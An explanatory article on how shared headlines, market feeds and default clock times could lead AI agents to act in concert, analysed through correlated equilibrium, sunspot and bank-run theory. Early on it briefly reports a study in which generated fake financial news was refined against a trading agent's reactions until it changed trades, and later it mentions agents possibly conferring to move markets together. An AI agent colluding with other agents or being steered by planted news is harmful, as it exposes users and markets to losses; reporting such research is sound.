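# Shared news feeds and clock times as accidental coordination devices for AI agents

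## How could a headline or a clock time coordinate agents that never communicate?

AI agents are programs that use a model, usually a language model, to choose and carry out actions such as trades or bookings for a user or a firm. Many of these agents take in the same headlines, index values and clock times. Game theorists have known for decades that a signal everyone sees can lead people to the same choice without communicating, even if the signal has nothing to do with the choice. Accidental coordination among AI agents would be the same effect among programs, caused by feeds and clocks that nobody set up for that purpose.

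Robinhood's trading agents are a documented example of shared inputs. On September 29, Robinhood (2026), an American online brokerage, announced a service in which customers set up agents that can analyse the market and trade "around the clock". By default, each agent has access to the same dozens of market data sources. The company also promised a feature called Loops, not yet available at the time, that would let customers set their agents to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold. Robinhood had let customers connect their own agents since May. By September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them, and the agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day (a count of tool uses, not trades). Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the roughly 29 million customers would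 get the new service, but Robinhood's announcement limits it to "eligible U.S. customers". Customers approve each trade by hand unless they switch that setting off, which makes synchronized trading less likely.

News headlines can change the trades that AI agents make. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed trading agents that read market data, write investment theses and place orders, some of them with real money. They describe a test in which a system wrote fake financial news and refined it against an agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. However, the items were finance news, so an agent that believed them had an ordinary reason to act on them.

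Clocks are as widely shared as news. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs saved tasks for its coding agent Claude Code hourly, nightly or weekly on its own servers, even when the user's laptop is closed. In the desktop version, a daily task starts at 9:00 AM local time unless the user picks another hour, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop*. Anthropic says Claude Code shifts run times because many tasks would otherwise call its servers at the same moment. In *Scheduled tasks*, the cloud data company Snowflake describes hourly tasks that start at the top of the hour and mentions no such shift.

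Agents may all act at nine simply because of a default setting. Whether this counts as coordination in the game theorist's sense depends on what each agent could gain or lose from the others' choices.

### Games, equilibria and signals

A game is a situation in which each agent's result, called its payoff, depends on the other agents' choices as well as its own. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. A coordination game has several equilibria because each agent does best by acting as the others do. For example, if everyone drives on the left, each driver does best to drive on the left, and the same is true of the right.

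In an anti-coordination game, each agent does best by acting differently from the others. Agents that all call the same server at nine are playing one, because each would get a faster answer by calling when the others are idle. Apartment hunting can be another. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes proactive assistants that watch for apartments across websites. If two hundred such assistants applied for the same apartment within a minute, most of their users would have done better with the applications spread out.

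News feeds and clocks can both serve as correlation devices, which are sources of signals that agents condition their actions on, so that the actions become statistically linked. A public signal is information that all agents see and know that the others see, while a private signal reaches only one agent. Either kind can be extrinsic, meaning that it affects payoffs only through what agents do in response to it. A coin toss, for example, is an extrinsic signal that is public if it happens in front of everyone and private if only one agent sees the result.

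Engineers sometimes build coordination devices on purpose. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that teams of warehouse robots and similar machines should have a coordinator that watches the whole system and sends out signals while the machines work. They rely on a result from the theory of correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann founded. The result is that a shared signal enlarges the set of joint behaviours a group can reach. A shared headline enlarges that set in the same way, although no coordinator sends it and nobody picks it for its effect on the group.

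### A fund with ten claimants

Suppose ten agents each hold a claim on a fund. Each must decide whether to withdraw or stay without seeing what the others do. Withdrawing pays 6. Staying pays 10 if fewer than four of the other nine withdraw, and 0 otherwise, because the fund can meet only a few withdrawals.

| | 0 to 3 of the other nine leave | 4 to 9 of the other nine leave |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays | 10 | 0 |
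| The agent leaves | 6 | 6 |

If all ten stay, each gets 10, and an agent that left alone would get 6. None gains by changing, so "all stay" is an equilibrium. If all ten leave, each gets 6, and an agent that stayed behind alone would get 0. So "all leave" is an equilibrium too, although every agent is worse off in it. No split between leavers and stayers lasts. With one, two or three leavers, each leaver would have done better to stay. With five or more, anyone still in the fund would have done better to go, and with exactly four all ten would want to switch. (There is one further equilibrium in which every agent leaves at random with a probability of about 35%, but it is fragile: the smallest lean towards leaving makes leaving the better choice for everyone.)

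An agent's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to at least four of the others leaving. Staying is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, and leaving is worth 6 for certain. Leaving is better when 10 × (1 − *p*) < 6, or when *p* is above 0.4, even if the agent has no doubts about the fund itself. Here, a program "expects" something if an estimate of what the others will do affects its choice, whether or not it has an inner life.

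Suppose all ten agents read a headline about a storm that has closed an airport on another continent, where the fund owns nothing, and each knows that the others read it. If each expects the others to ignore it, *p* stays near zero and all ten stay. But if each expects the others to leave after a storm headline, *p* is close to 1 and leaving is the best choice, so all ten leave and the expectation proves correct. Economists call such an outcome a sunspot equilibrium because it depends on an extrinsic signal. If a storm headline appears on one day in ten and the agents choose afresh each day, they average 9.6 if they all leave after storm headlines, compared with 10 if they all ignore them. But when the others leave, no agent can do better by being the only one to stay.

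The payoffs alone do not select between the two patterns. The storm headline can coordinate the agents only if they already have matching expectations about how others will respond to it. This requirement is the weak point in any account of accidental coordination, and most of the useful evidence concerns whether AI agents would ever form such expectations.

It also matters that the signal is public and not just widely read. Suppose an agent has seen the headline and expects the others to leave if they read it and stay if they missed it. If it gives each of the other nine the same independent chance of having read it, leaving is the better choice only when that chance exceeds about 35%. The chance would be well above 35% for a story in a feed that most agents use by default, but not for a story in an obscure feed.

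A clock time can coordinate the agents in the same way. If they have come to expect withdrawals at nine o'clock on the first of the month, each puts more than a 40% probability on the others leaving then. Agents that all start at nine, read the same overnight news and act at once also can't watch one another first. Each has to guess what the others will do, and in the fund those guesses decide the outcome.

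### Three causes of simultaneous action

Ten withdrawals in the same second could have at least three quite different causes, and an observer cannot tell which from the timing alone.

The simplest way is a common response to information, in which agents act alike because the same information gives each of them the same reason to act, whatever the others do. Suppose the headline had reported that the fund lost most of its assets overnight, so that staying now pays 4 at best. Leaving pays 6, so it is better even for an agent that is sure the other nine will stay. All ten therefore leave without needing to predict what the others will do.

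Another cause is the use of the same model, which researchers call monoculture when many decision-makers share the same or similar models. In the demonstration that Roberts saw, a Robinhood customer could choose from three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. If one of those models tended to treat any alarming word as grounds to sell, every agent running on it might sell after the storm headline. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rival changed how market data appeared to an agent, but not the numbers, and the agent's pricing still shifted. This could happen without the agent considering what anyone else would do. The researchers also report that agents' decisions are not reliably repeatable on identical inputs, so a shared model makes identical action more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A default start time of nine o'clock is a similar cause, since the agents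 act at the same time because one company designed them alike.

In the example of the fund and its storm headline, the cause is coordination on a signal. Each agent acts on the signal only because it expects the others to do so.

Real cases will often mix these. Suppose the headline is mildly bad for the fund and lowers the payoff from staying from 10 to 9. Staying is still better if the others stay, since leaving pays 6, but leaving is now better once *p* exceeds one third instead of 0.4. If all ten agents then leave, the information explains a small part of the exit and their expectations about one another explain the rest. Sharing a model can also contribute to those expectations, if an agent reasons that copies of itself will probably do whatever it does.

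Different causes of joint behaviour can mix, which makes them easy to group under one term. Ren and colleagues, for instance, use "systemic risk" for the question of whether agents "herd, collude or fail together". The term suits a supervisor who worries about the size of the fall, but it does not identify the cause.

### Four checks

The first check is whether the signal bears on payoffs. If it does, the agents may simply be responding to the same news, so the fact that many of them moved does not by itself show coordination. A storm headline counts as extrinsic for a fund with no property near the storm, but it would be ordinary news for an airline's shares. Few real headlines are completely irrelevant to payoffs, so in practice the check is often whether the news was big enough to justify the response by itself.

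The next check is whether an agent's best action depends on what others do, and whether there is more than one equilibrium. If staying in the fund paid 10 however many agents left, an extrinsic headline would give a sensible agent no reason to leave, and any mass exit after it would need another cause, such as a quirk of the model. Many everyday tasks fail this check. For example, an agent that reviews a programmer's code at nine each morning gains nothing from other agents doing the same.

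Even when both conditions hold, agents may respond for reasons unrelated to what they expect the others to do. To test for this, an experimenter can place one agent in the fund with nine simple programs that always stay, tell the agent that they always stay, and show it the storm headline. An agent that was coordinating will now stay, while one that still leaves is reacting to the headline itself. This test is hard to run on a live market, where nobody can control what the other participants do. Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute, because stated reasoning can misstate why the agent acted, and Ren and colleagues rank it as the weakest evidence for that reason.

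The remaining check replaces the public signal with private ones. Suppose each of the ten agents sees a storm headline on one day in ten, drawn separately, and all of them know this. An agent that sees a storm headline can calculate that the chance of at least four of the other nine seeing one that day is about 0.8%, far below the 40% at which leaving becomes worthwhile. If it had been leaving because it expected the others to leave, it should stop. An agent with a quirk about storms will still leave whenever it sees a storm headline, and so will an agent whose private headline carries real bad news about the fund. The test should therefore measure whether agents still respond to their own headlines, not whether they leave at the same time, because separate signals spread the withdrawals over different days whatever the cause.

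### Signals and messages

All of this assumes that the agents only read shared information and don't write messages to one another. Roberts worries that trading agents might "begin to confer with one another" and move in or out of an asset together. Those agents would be communicating, so they could agree on a plan directly, as could agents that leave messages for others in a forum, a shared document or any other medium. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between messages that agents generate from their own local information and a signal that comes from a separate coordinator.

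A clock is clearly a signal rather than a means of communication, since no agent can change the time. The same is true of a news feed, as long as the agents don't write the news. Market prices and index values are harder to classify. Traders don't use prices to send anyone a message, but every trade can move a price slightly, so the price that agents read next partly reflects what other agents have just done.

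## What can a shared signal achieve according to correlated-equilibrium theory?

Game theorists had long allowed agents to randomize their choices, each by tossing its own coin. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, let agents base their choices on any events they can observe, such as a horse race or an election, and let different agents observe related events. Even an event outside the game can link the agents' actions, because an agent that sees the result learns something about what the others will do.

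The outcome is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by changing how it responds to its signal while the others respond as before. Aumann (1987) simplified this definition in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Chance draws a combination of actions, one for each agent, and each agent sees only its own action, as a suggestion. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if every agent does best by following its suggestion when the others follow theirs. This requirement is called the obedience condition.

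As a formula, let p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the probability that agent i receives the suggestion aᵢ while the others receive a₋ᵢ, and let uᵢ be agent i's payoff. Then for every agent i, every suggestion aᵢ and every alternative action bᵢ:

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

The sum covers every combination of suggestions the other agents might have received. An agent that receives the suggestion aᵢ does not know which combination the others received, but it knows how likely each one is, and on average it must do at least as well by playing aᵢ as by switching to bᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' suggestions are statistically independent.

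Some attractive arrangements are not correlated equilibria. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and its partner 0. A coin toss that picked one agent to defect and the other to cooperate would give each an average of 3. But the agent told to cooperate would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting, so it would not follow the suggestion.

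### The game of Chicken

Suppose two agents need the same server. Each can yield by sending a small job or dare by sending a large one, and two large jobs crash the server. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. With Aumann's payoffs, and the row agent's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | Column agent yields | Column agent dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row agent dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

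The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent dares and the other yields. In the third, each agent yields with probability two thirds and gets 4.67 on average. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, since either agent could get 7 instead of 6 by daring.

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review by Forges and Ray (2024), describes a device from Aumann's 1974 paper that does better. It draws A, B or C with equal probability. The row agent learns only whether the draw was A, and dares if it was. The column agent learns only whether the draw was C, and dares if it was. Each agent yields otherwise. The payoffs are (7,2), (6,6) or (2,7), each a third of the time, so each agent averages 5.

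Both suggestions pass the obedience check. An agent advised to yield knows the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding gives it an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so it yields. An agent advised to dare knows the other will yield. Daring then gives it 7 and yielding gives 6, so it dares.

The device works only because it limits what each agent learns about the draw. If both agents knew that the draw was B, each would expect the other to yield, and each would dare. A public signal, which everyone sees identically, removes this uncertainty. After any such signal, each agent's action must be a best response to the other's, so the two are playing a Nash equilibrium. A public signal can therefore only select one Nash equilibrium or average several. The fund's sunspot equilibrium, with a payoff of 9.6, was such an average.

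In Chicken, a public coin that alternates at random between (2,7) and (7,2) pays 4.5 each. No public signal can pay both agents more than 4.67. Private signals extend the range in both directions, as these examples show:

| Arrangement | Both yield | One dares | Both dare | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent randomizing (Nash) | 44% | 44% | 11% | 4.67 |
| Public coin | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.5 |
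| Aumann's private device | 33% | 67% | 0% | 5 |
| Best private device | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5.25 |
| A harmful private device | 0% | 90% | 10% | 4.05 |

The figure of 5.25 comes from Forges and Ray's formula for the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium of Chicken. The harmful device also satisfies the obedience condition. An agent told to dare has an 82% chance that the other will yield, so its expected payoff is 5.73 from daring and 5.27 from yielding. It does better by daring even though the pair crash the server one time in ten. An engineer would choose the best device, but nobody chooses an accidental signal for its results, so there is no reason to expect it to be a good one.

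In some games, signals of either kind make no difference. Forges and Ray cite a proof by Liu (1996) that the only correlated equilibrium in a standard model of competing producers, with linear demand and a constant cost for each extra unit, is the model's one Nash equilibrium. If AI agents set output in such a market, a headline about a storm elsewhere could not change what they produce in equilibrium.

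### When does a public feed become partly private?

Two agents that read the same feed can easily get different signals. Suppose that a strike, an election or a storm leads the news each morning, with equal probability. One agent's summary covers only strikes and the other's only storms. If each agent dares when its summary contains a story and yields when it is empty, they reproduce Aumann's device and get an average payoff of 5 each.

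Both agents in this example follow the same rule. If their summaries were identical, they would both dare or both yield, and neither outcome is an equilibrium. To use a public coin, the agents need some other difference between them, such as their account numbers, to settle which of them dares on heads. A public signal can therefore lead agents that run on the same model to all leave a fund, where the same action suits everyone, much more easily than it can help them take turns.

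Delays and missed updates also make a feed partly private. In the fund example, suppose a storm headline still appears on one day in ten, but on half of those days a fault delays the feed for five of the ten agents, chosen at random, who must decide without seeing the headline. All ten know about the fault but not when it occurs. An agent that sees the headline knows that at least four others have seen it too. If they leave after storm headlines, the agent gets 0 by staying and 6 by leaving. An agent that sees no headline has only a 2.7% chance of having missed one, so it stays. Leaving after seeing a storm headline and staying otherwise is therefore a correlated equilibrium.

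On a faulty day, five agents leave and get 6 each, while the other five stay and get nothing. This split could not last if all ten knew who had seen what. The average payoff over all days falls to 9.45, from 9.6 when everyone sees the headline on time. Nobody gains from the extra privacy here, although in Chicken it raised both agents' payoffs.

How private a feed is also depends on when agents decide. A three-second delay matters a lot to agents that trade within a second, but makes no difference to agents that act an hour later. Lee and colleagues face a related choice when designing signals for teams of machines, between one signal shared by the whole team and a separate signal for each machine. The shared signal is simpler for the coordinator to choose, but it may limit what the team can do.

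### Why no designer is needed

Agents can coordinate by responding to events they observe, without anyone issuing suggestions. As Forges and Ray point out, no mediator explicitly appears in Aumann's original approach. Aumann later proved that agents can sustain the same patterns of action by responding to events as by following direct suggestions. If ten agents each leave the fund after a storm headline, the headline has the same effect as a suggestion to leave, whoever wrote it and for whatever purpose. The agents need only a shared mapping from signals to actions, meaning that their responses to the signal fit together.

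Ordinary information can replace a public lottery. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) studies games in which each player chooses when to stop, and payoffs depend on who stops first and when. Earlier work on a simpler class of these games gave the players a random public number at every stage. The paper proves that if the information players already observe stays unpredictable enough over time, the game has an approximate equilibrium without these numbers, meaning that no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

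A news feed could plausibly supply that sort of unpredictability, but a clock cannot, because everyone knows what it will show next. Agents could still use a clock to take turns. If two agents swapped roles in Chicken between odd and even days, they would average 4.5 each, as they do with the public coin.

Designers can build a margin for error into a signal, which accidental signals lack. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) simulates a coordinator that recommends which aircraft each airline should release for departure. The coordinator has only estimates of the airlines' costs, so it chooses recommendations that the airlines will probably want to follow even if those estimates are somewhat wrong. In Aumann's device, an agent that should yield gains only half a point by doing so, and an error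 about the payoffs slightly larger than that would lead it to dare.

Real agents make errors of this kind. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 individual decisions from six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and also used data on human players. Neither the models nor the people satisfied every obedience condition exactly. The paper therefore replaces the zero in the condition with a small allowance for each player and action. This lets the theory make approximate predictions for imperfect agents, but it also permits more outcomes.

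### Learning a correlated equilibrium

Agents that start with no shared mapping may still acquire one by playing repeatedly. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) considers two agents that forecast each other's actions. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days that were given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. If both agents make calibrated forecasts and choose their best action given those forecasts, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In almost every game, each correlated equilibrium is the long-run result of some pair of calibrated forecasting rules.

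The agents have no outside device. Their actions become linked because both base their forecasts on the record of past play.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) obtains a similar result with agents that use regret instead of forecasts. An agent that has just yielded calculates how much more it would have earned, averaged over all rounds played so far, if it had dared every time it yielded. If this amount is positive, it is the agent's regret, and the agent switches to daring with a probability proportional to it. Otherwise, the agent yields again.

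If all agents follow this procedure, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one, because regret and obedience are almost the same calculation. With the observed frequencies in place of the probabilities p, the obedience condition requires that no agent would have gained by switching from one action to another every time it played the first. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that play approaches the set exactly when all such regrets fade to zero. They describe the common history as a "natural coordination device".

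Agents in Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* learn with even less information. Each knows only its available actions and the payoffs it has received, not its payoff table, how many other agents there are or what they do. If the frequencies of play converge under this procedure, they still converge to a correlated equilibrium. An agent does not estimate the others' behaviour, but that behaviour affects its payoffs and therefore its habits. If the others behaved differently, its habits would eventually change too.

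Many common learning algorithms offer only the weaker guarantee that no single fixed action would have done much better over the whole run. Play then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which is larger than the set of correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent would commit to following the device before seeing its suggestion, but might want to back out afterwards. Forges and Ray note that the two sets coincide when each agent has only two actions, as in Chicken.

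Software agents can learn quickly. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on total regret for one widely used algorithm. Applied to Chicken, the bound puts average regret below half a point within about 140 rounds, which would take under two and a half hours at one round a minute. The estimate applies only to agents that adjust to their results as this algorithm does, not to agents that start afresh each round.

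None of these theorems implies that agents will use any particular headline. The set of correlated equilibria contains every Nash equilibrium, including those in which all agents ignore the news, and play can converge to the set without settling on one point in it. The correlating device in the theorems is the history of play itself, so agents could become correlated through their shared past while ignoring the feed. A price chart is closer to such a history than a news story is, because it partly records what other traders have done.

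Foster and Vohra also give an example in which a shared count of the rounds links the agents' actions without producing a correlated equilibrium. Two agents each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Each forecasts a 50% chance that the other will show heads, so it is indifferent between heads and tails. Both happen to break the tie by showing heads on even-numbered rounds and tails on odd ones. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the sides match every time, so the losing agent could gain by switching. This pattern is more like scheduled tasks that all start at nine because of a default. To rule it out, Foster and Vohra require each agent to break ties the same way every round.

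### Where would a shared mapping come from?

Coordination still depends on matching expectations, and this is the weak point because a storm headline doesn't indicate whether to leave a fund or stay in it. In experiments that Forges and Ray review, more people coordinated when the signal named an action than when it was a code. This leaves open why separate agents would attach the same meaning to the storm.

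Agents may not need to agree beforehand on the meaning of a shared signal, such as a report of a storm. Aumann showed in 1987 that agents play a correlated equilibrium if each maximizes its expected payoff given its information, all of them know this about one another (and know that they know it, and so on), and all start from the same prior probabilities. However they respond to the storm, each agent's response will be the best available given its information and the others' strategies. But the agents' priors cover one another's actions as well as the weather, so assuming that these priors are the same assumes much of the agreement that needs explaining.

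Aumann defended the common-prior assumption by arguing that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Hédoin (2016) calls the assumption controversial in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*. Without it, Aumann's theorem yields only a "subjective" correlated equilibrium, which rules out very little. In one of Aumann's examples, two agents play a game in which one's gain is always the other's loss, yet each expects to win 3. AI agents that learned from similar text may come closer to a common prior than people do, but their users' instructions and private data make their probabilities diverge.

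Similar training can also create matching expectations more directly. Aumann imagines a player who knows that two others went to the same business school but not what the school teaches. This player would expect the two to act alike but couldn't guess how. An agent might likewise expect other agents on the same model to respond alike to a storm. If it runs on that model itself, it can guess their response better than Aumann's outsider could. Conventions may similarly create matching expectations among people. The economist Herbert Gintis builds on Aumann's theorem to describe social norms as the "choreographer" of a correlated equilibrium.

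Finally, agents could learn the mapping from experience, provided that they treat storm days separately from other days. Zhang and colleagues study agents that keep their regret low for each signal they see, for example by running a separate learning algorithm for each. They show that an outsider can steer such agents towards a chosen outcome with a combination of signals and payments. A storm headline comes with no payments. Low regret is compatible with all ten claimants staying on storm days and with all ten leaving, because in either case none has any regret about its choice.

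Chance could decide between them. Suppose five of the ten agents happen to withdraw on the first storm day, for unrelated reasons. The other five get 0 and would have got 6 by withdrawing. Their regret applies only to staying on storm days, so they are more likely to withdraw at the next storm headline but stay as before on ordinary days.

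## When can a signal that carries no information decide an outcome?

Economists call an extrinsic signal a "sunspot", a name that mocks William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist who tried to explain booms and slumps by the sunspot cycle. Karl Shell, who introduced the idea with David Cass, later called the name a "totally unfair spoof" of Jevons in the slides for a talk, *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2015). Real sunspots could affect the economy through harvests, but in *Sunspot Equilibrium*, Shell (2007) judges such effects to be "probably very small".

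If Jevons had been right that sunspots affect harvests, they would have been ordinary information, and a grain trader who expected a poor harvest would have had a reason to buy whatever other traders did. Cass and Shell's sunspots give nobody such a reason. The boundary between the two kinds of signal is gradual, however. Shell cites a proof that ordinary equilibria can approach a sunspot equilibrium as the event's real effect shrinks to zero. A headline with a tiny effect on the ten-agent fund could therefore play the same role as the storm headline, which has no effect on it.

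### What Cass and Shell proved

In 1977 Shell wrote the first sunspot model, which described an economy where the value of money varied at random. Costas Azariadis obtained similar results in a more conventional macroeconomic model in 1981. Both models combined overlapping generations, an endless future and government debt, so it was hard to tell which of these let sunspots matter. In *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), Cass and Shell isolated the role of overlapping generations.

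Their model has two goods and two possible states of the world, sunspots and no sunspots. Each person's tastes and starting goods are the same in both states. Members of an older generation first trade securities that pay out only if sunspots appear, or only if they don't. Then sunspots either appear or don't, a younger generation is born, and both generations trade goods. The younger people can't insure against sunspots because the securities market closed before they were born.

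Cass and Shell proved that sunspots cannot matter if everyone can trade the securities and agrees on the probability of sunspots. Suppose sunspots have a 50% chance of occurring, and someone in equilibrium consumes 12 units of a good with sunspots and 8 without. It would be possible to give everyone their average consumption across the two states, which is 10 units for this person, because total supply is the same in both. Everyone in the model dislikes risk, so anyone whose consumption varied would prefer the average. But under a standard theorem, an equilibrium with a full set of markets leaves no way to make some people better off without harming others, so the supposed equilibrium cannot exist.

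The result changes when some people cannot insure. In the simplest case, nobody can trade the securities and the goods market has two equilibrium prices. If everyone expects one price when sunspots appear and the other when they don't, both expectations come true. Sunspots can also matter when only some people are shut out of the securities market. In an appendix, Cass and Shell construct an economy with two older people and one younger person that has a single equilibrium if everyone ignores sunspots, and at least one more if they don't. So sunspots can matter even when there aren't already several equilibria to choose between. But all these economies also have an equilibrium in which sunspots have no effect, so the theorem shows only that sunspots can matter.

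Sunspots are bound to matter if people disagree about their probability, because people will then bet on them. Shell lists other conditions under which they can matter, including missing markets, an endless future and firms with the power to set prices. In *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots*, Maskin and Tirole (1987) found that in a simple economy with a limited future, sunspots lead to new prices and allocations only if people observe them differently. Similarly, in Chicken, only private signals could produce more than an average of the Nash equilibria.

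An AI agent that starts work at nine is in a similar position to the younger generation, because it cannot have insured against a headline from the night before. But in the ten-agent fund, insurance against storm headlines would not help even if every agent could buy it. When all ten agents leave after a storm headline, each gets 6 instead of 10, so none of them gains anything it could use to compensate the others. Suppose an outside insurer paid each agent 4 after every storm headline. An agent that left with the others would then get 10 and one that stayed behind would get 4, so leaving would still be the better choice.

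### The bank run

The fund is a simplified version of the bank-run model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a worked example. A hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank, which invests the money in long-term projects. Each project returns 2 if the bank holds it to the end but 1 if the bank ends it early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, and the bank can't verify afterwards who they were.

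The bank offers 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. People who invested alone and ended a project early would get only 1, so the bank insures them against needing money early. If only the 25 depositors who need money early withdraw, the bank pays out 32 and keeps 68 invested. The 68 grows to 136, which gives each of the 75 patient depositors 1.81. They prefer this to 1.28, so waiting is an equilibrium.

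The same promise makes the bank fragile, because every early payment of 1.28 uses up more than one depositor's share.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 1.44 |
| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 0.69 |
| 79 or more | 0 |

Once 57 people withdraw, waiting pays less than 1.28. A patient depositor who expects that many withdrawals should therefore withdraw too. If everyone withdraws, the bank can pay only 78 people in full, and anyone who waited gets nothing. So a run is also an equilibrium, even though the bank's investments are sound.

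The tipping point is close to the fund's. Since 25 people withdraw in any case, 57 withdrawals mean that 32 of the 75 patient depositors, or 43%, have lost confidence. In the fund, staying is no longer worthwhile once four of the other nine agents, or 44%, leave.

Diamond and Dybvig suggested that a "commonly observed random variable" could select between the two equilibria. Their examples were a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast and sunspots. All but the sunspots may carry real information about a bank, but the model does not require them to. According to Diamond, a newspaper story could start a run even if many depositors knew it was inaccurate, because they could still expect others to act on it. Such a signal has to reach nearly all depositors, and they have to believe it has reached the others.

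Diamond and Dybvig argue that although people wouldn't deposit money in a bank if they expected a run, they will if a run is unlikely enough, because the bank serves them well the rest of the time. Shell and James Peck later confirmed this in a model that included the decision to deposit. The best contract for depositors left some risk of a run when that risk was small, and ruled runs out when it was large.

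Predictability also matters for clock times. Shell notes that, roughly speaking, where people can base their expectations on sunspots, they can also base them on the calendar. But depositors could not keep expecting a run at nine, because the bank serves withdrawals in order until its money runs out. Each depositor would want to withdraw at 8:59, and then earlier still. A surprise headline gives them no time to get ahead of each other. Nine o'clock could still serve as a signal in the fund, because leaving pays 6 however many others leave. It could also serve for agents that run only on a schedule and cannot act at 8:59.

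Changing the rules can remove the run equilibrium. If the bank in Diamond's example stopped paying after 25 withdrawals, every patient depositor would be sure of receiving 1.81 by waiting, so no signal would give them a reason to run. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need money early, while government deposit insurance works even when that number varies.

### How small private doubts remove the second equilibrium

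In both the fund and the bank, everyone knows exactly how many withdrawals it takes to make waiting a mistake. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) assumed instead that each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, only one equilibrium survives as the errors shrink towards zero. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea in 1998 to currency attacks, which succeed only if enough speculators join in.

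The fund example shows how the argument works. The breaking point is the number of other agents that must leave before staying pays nothing. It was four in the original example, but suppose now that it can vary and that each agent estimates it from its own data, with a small error. Suppose also that there is some chance, however small, that the fund fails even if nobody leaves, and some chance that it survives any number of withdrawals.

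An agent leaves if its data suggest that the fund is hopeless, whatever it expects the others to do. An agent with a slightly better estimate knows that several others may have seen worse figures and will leave. Since a weak fund cannot survive even a few withdrawals, this agent leaves too. Agents with somewhat better estimates must then allow for its departure, and the reasoning continues upwards. A similar chain runs downwards from agents that are sure the fund is safe. The two chains meet at a threshold estimate, below which agents leave and above which they stay.

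We can find the threshold by considering an agent whose estimate lies exactly on it. Because the errors are small and private, this agent can't tell where its estimate ranks among the ten. So from its point of view, the number of others with lower estimates, who will leave, is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) summarize the rule as a best response to a uniform belief.

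With a breaking point of four, six of those ten possibilities (four to nine leavers) ruin anyone who stays. The probability of ruin is 60%, above the 40% at which leaving becomes worthwhile, so the agent leaves. With a breaking point of seven, the probability is 30% and it stays. At six, the probability is exactly 40%, and staying and leaving are equally good.

The storm headline does not change the agents' threshold, because each step of the reasoning holds equally on storm days and on other days. Heinemann and Moradi (2018) report in *Sunspots in Global Games* that, in global games with a single equilibrium, agents generally ignore sunspots even when they can observe them for free.

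Removing sunspots does not necessarily improve the outcome. In the original fund, with a breaking point of four, the remaining equilibrium is for all ten agents to leave every day and get 6 each, less than the 9.6 they averaged when they left only after storm headlines.

### How precise public information brings sunspots back

The argument depends on agents having enough private information. If they also share precise public information about how strong the fund is, an agent with a slightly worse private estimate will mostly ignore its own data and expect the others to do the same. The reasoning from each end then stops before the two meet, and several equilibria can survive.

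Heinemann and Moradi give a condition from Morris and Shin's work for a version with very many agents. Let α be the precision of the public information and β the precision of each private signal, where precision means one divided by the variance. There is a single equilibrium if

α² / β ≤ 2π

A single equilibrium is guaranteed only if the typical error (standard deviation) of private signals is no more than about 2.5 times the square of the typical error of public information. Both are errors in estimating the share of agents, from 0 to 1, who must cooperate for success. If the public error is 10 percentage points, the private error must be no more than about 2.5 points. If the public error falls to 5 points, the private error must fall to about 0.6 points. Better public data can therefore make the outcome harder to predict unless private data improve much faster.

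AI agents may often fail to meet this condition. Agents that take most of their data from the same default feeds have little private information. If they also run on the same model, they will probably make similar errors in reading the feeds, so each agent's estimate gives it little information that the others lack. An agent with access to its user's records or specialist data would come closer to the case Carlsson and van Damme studied.

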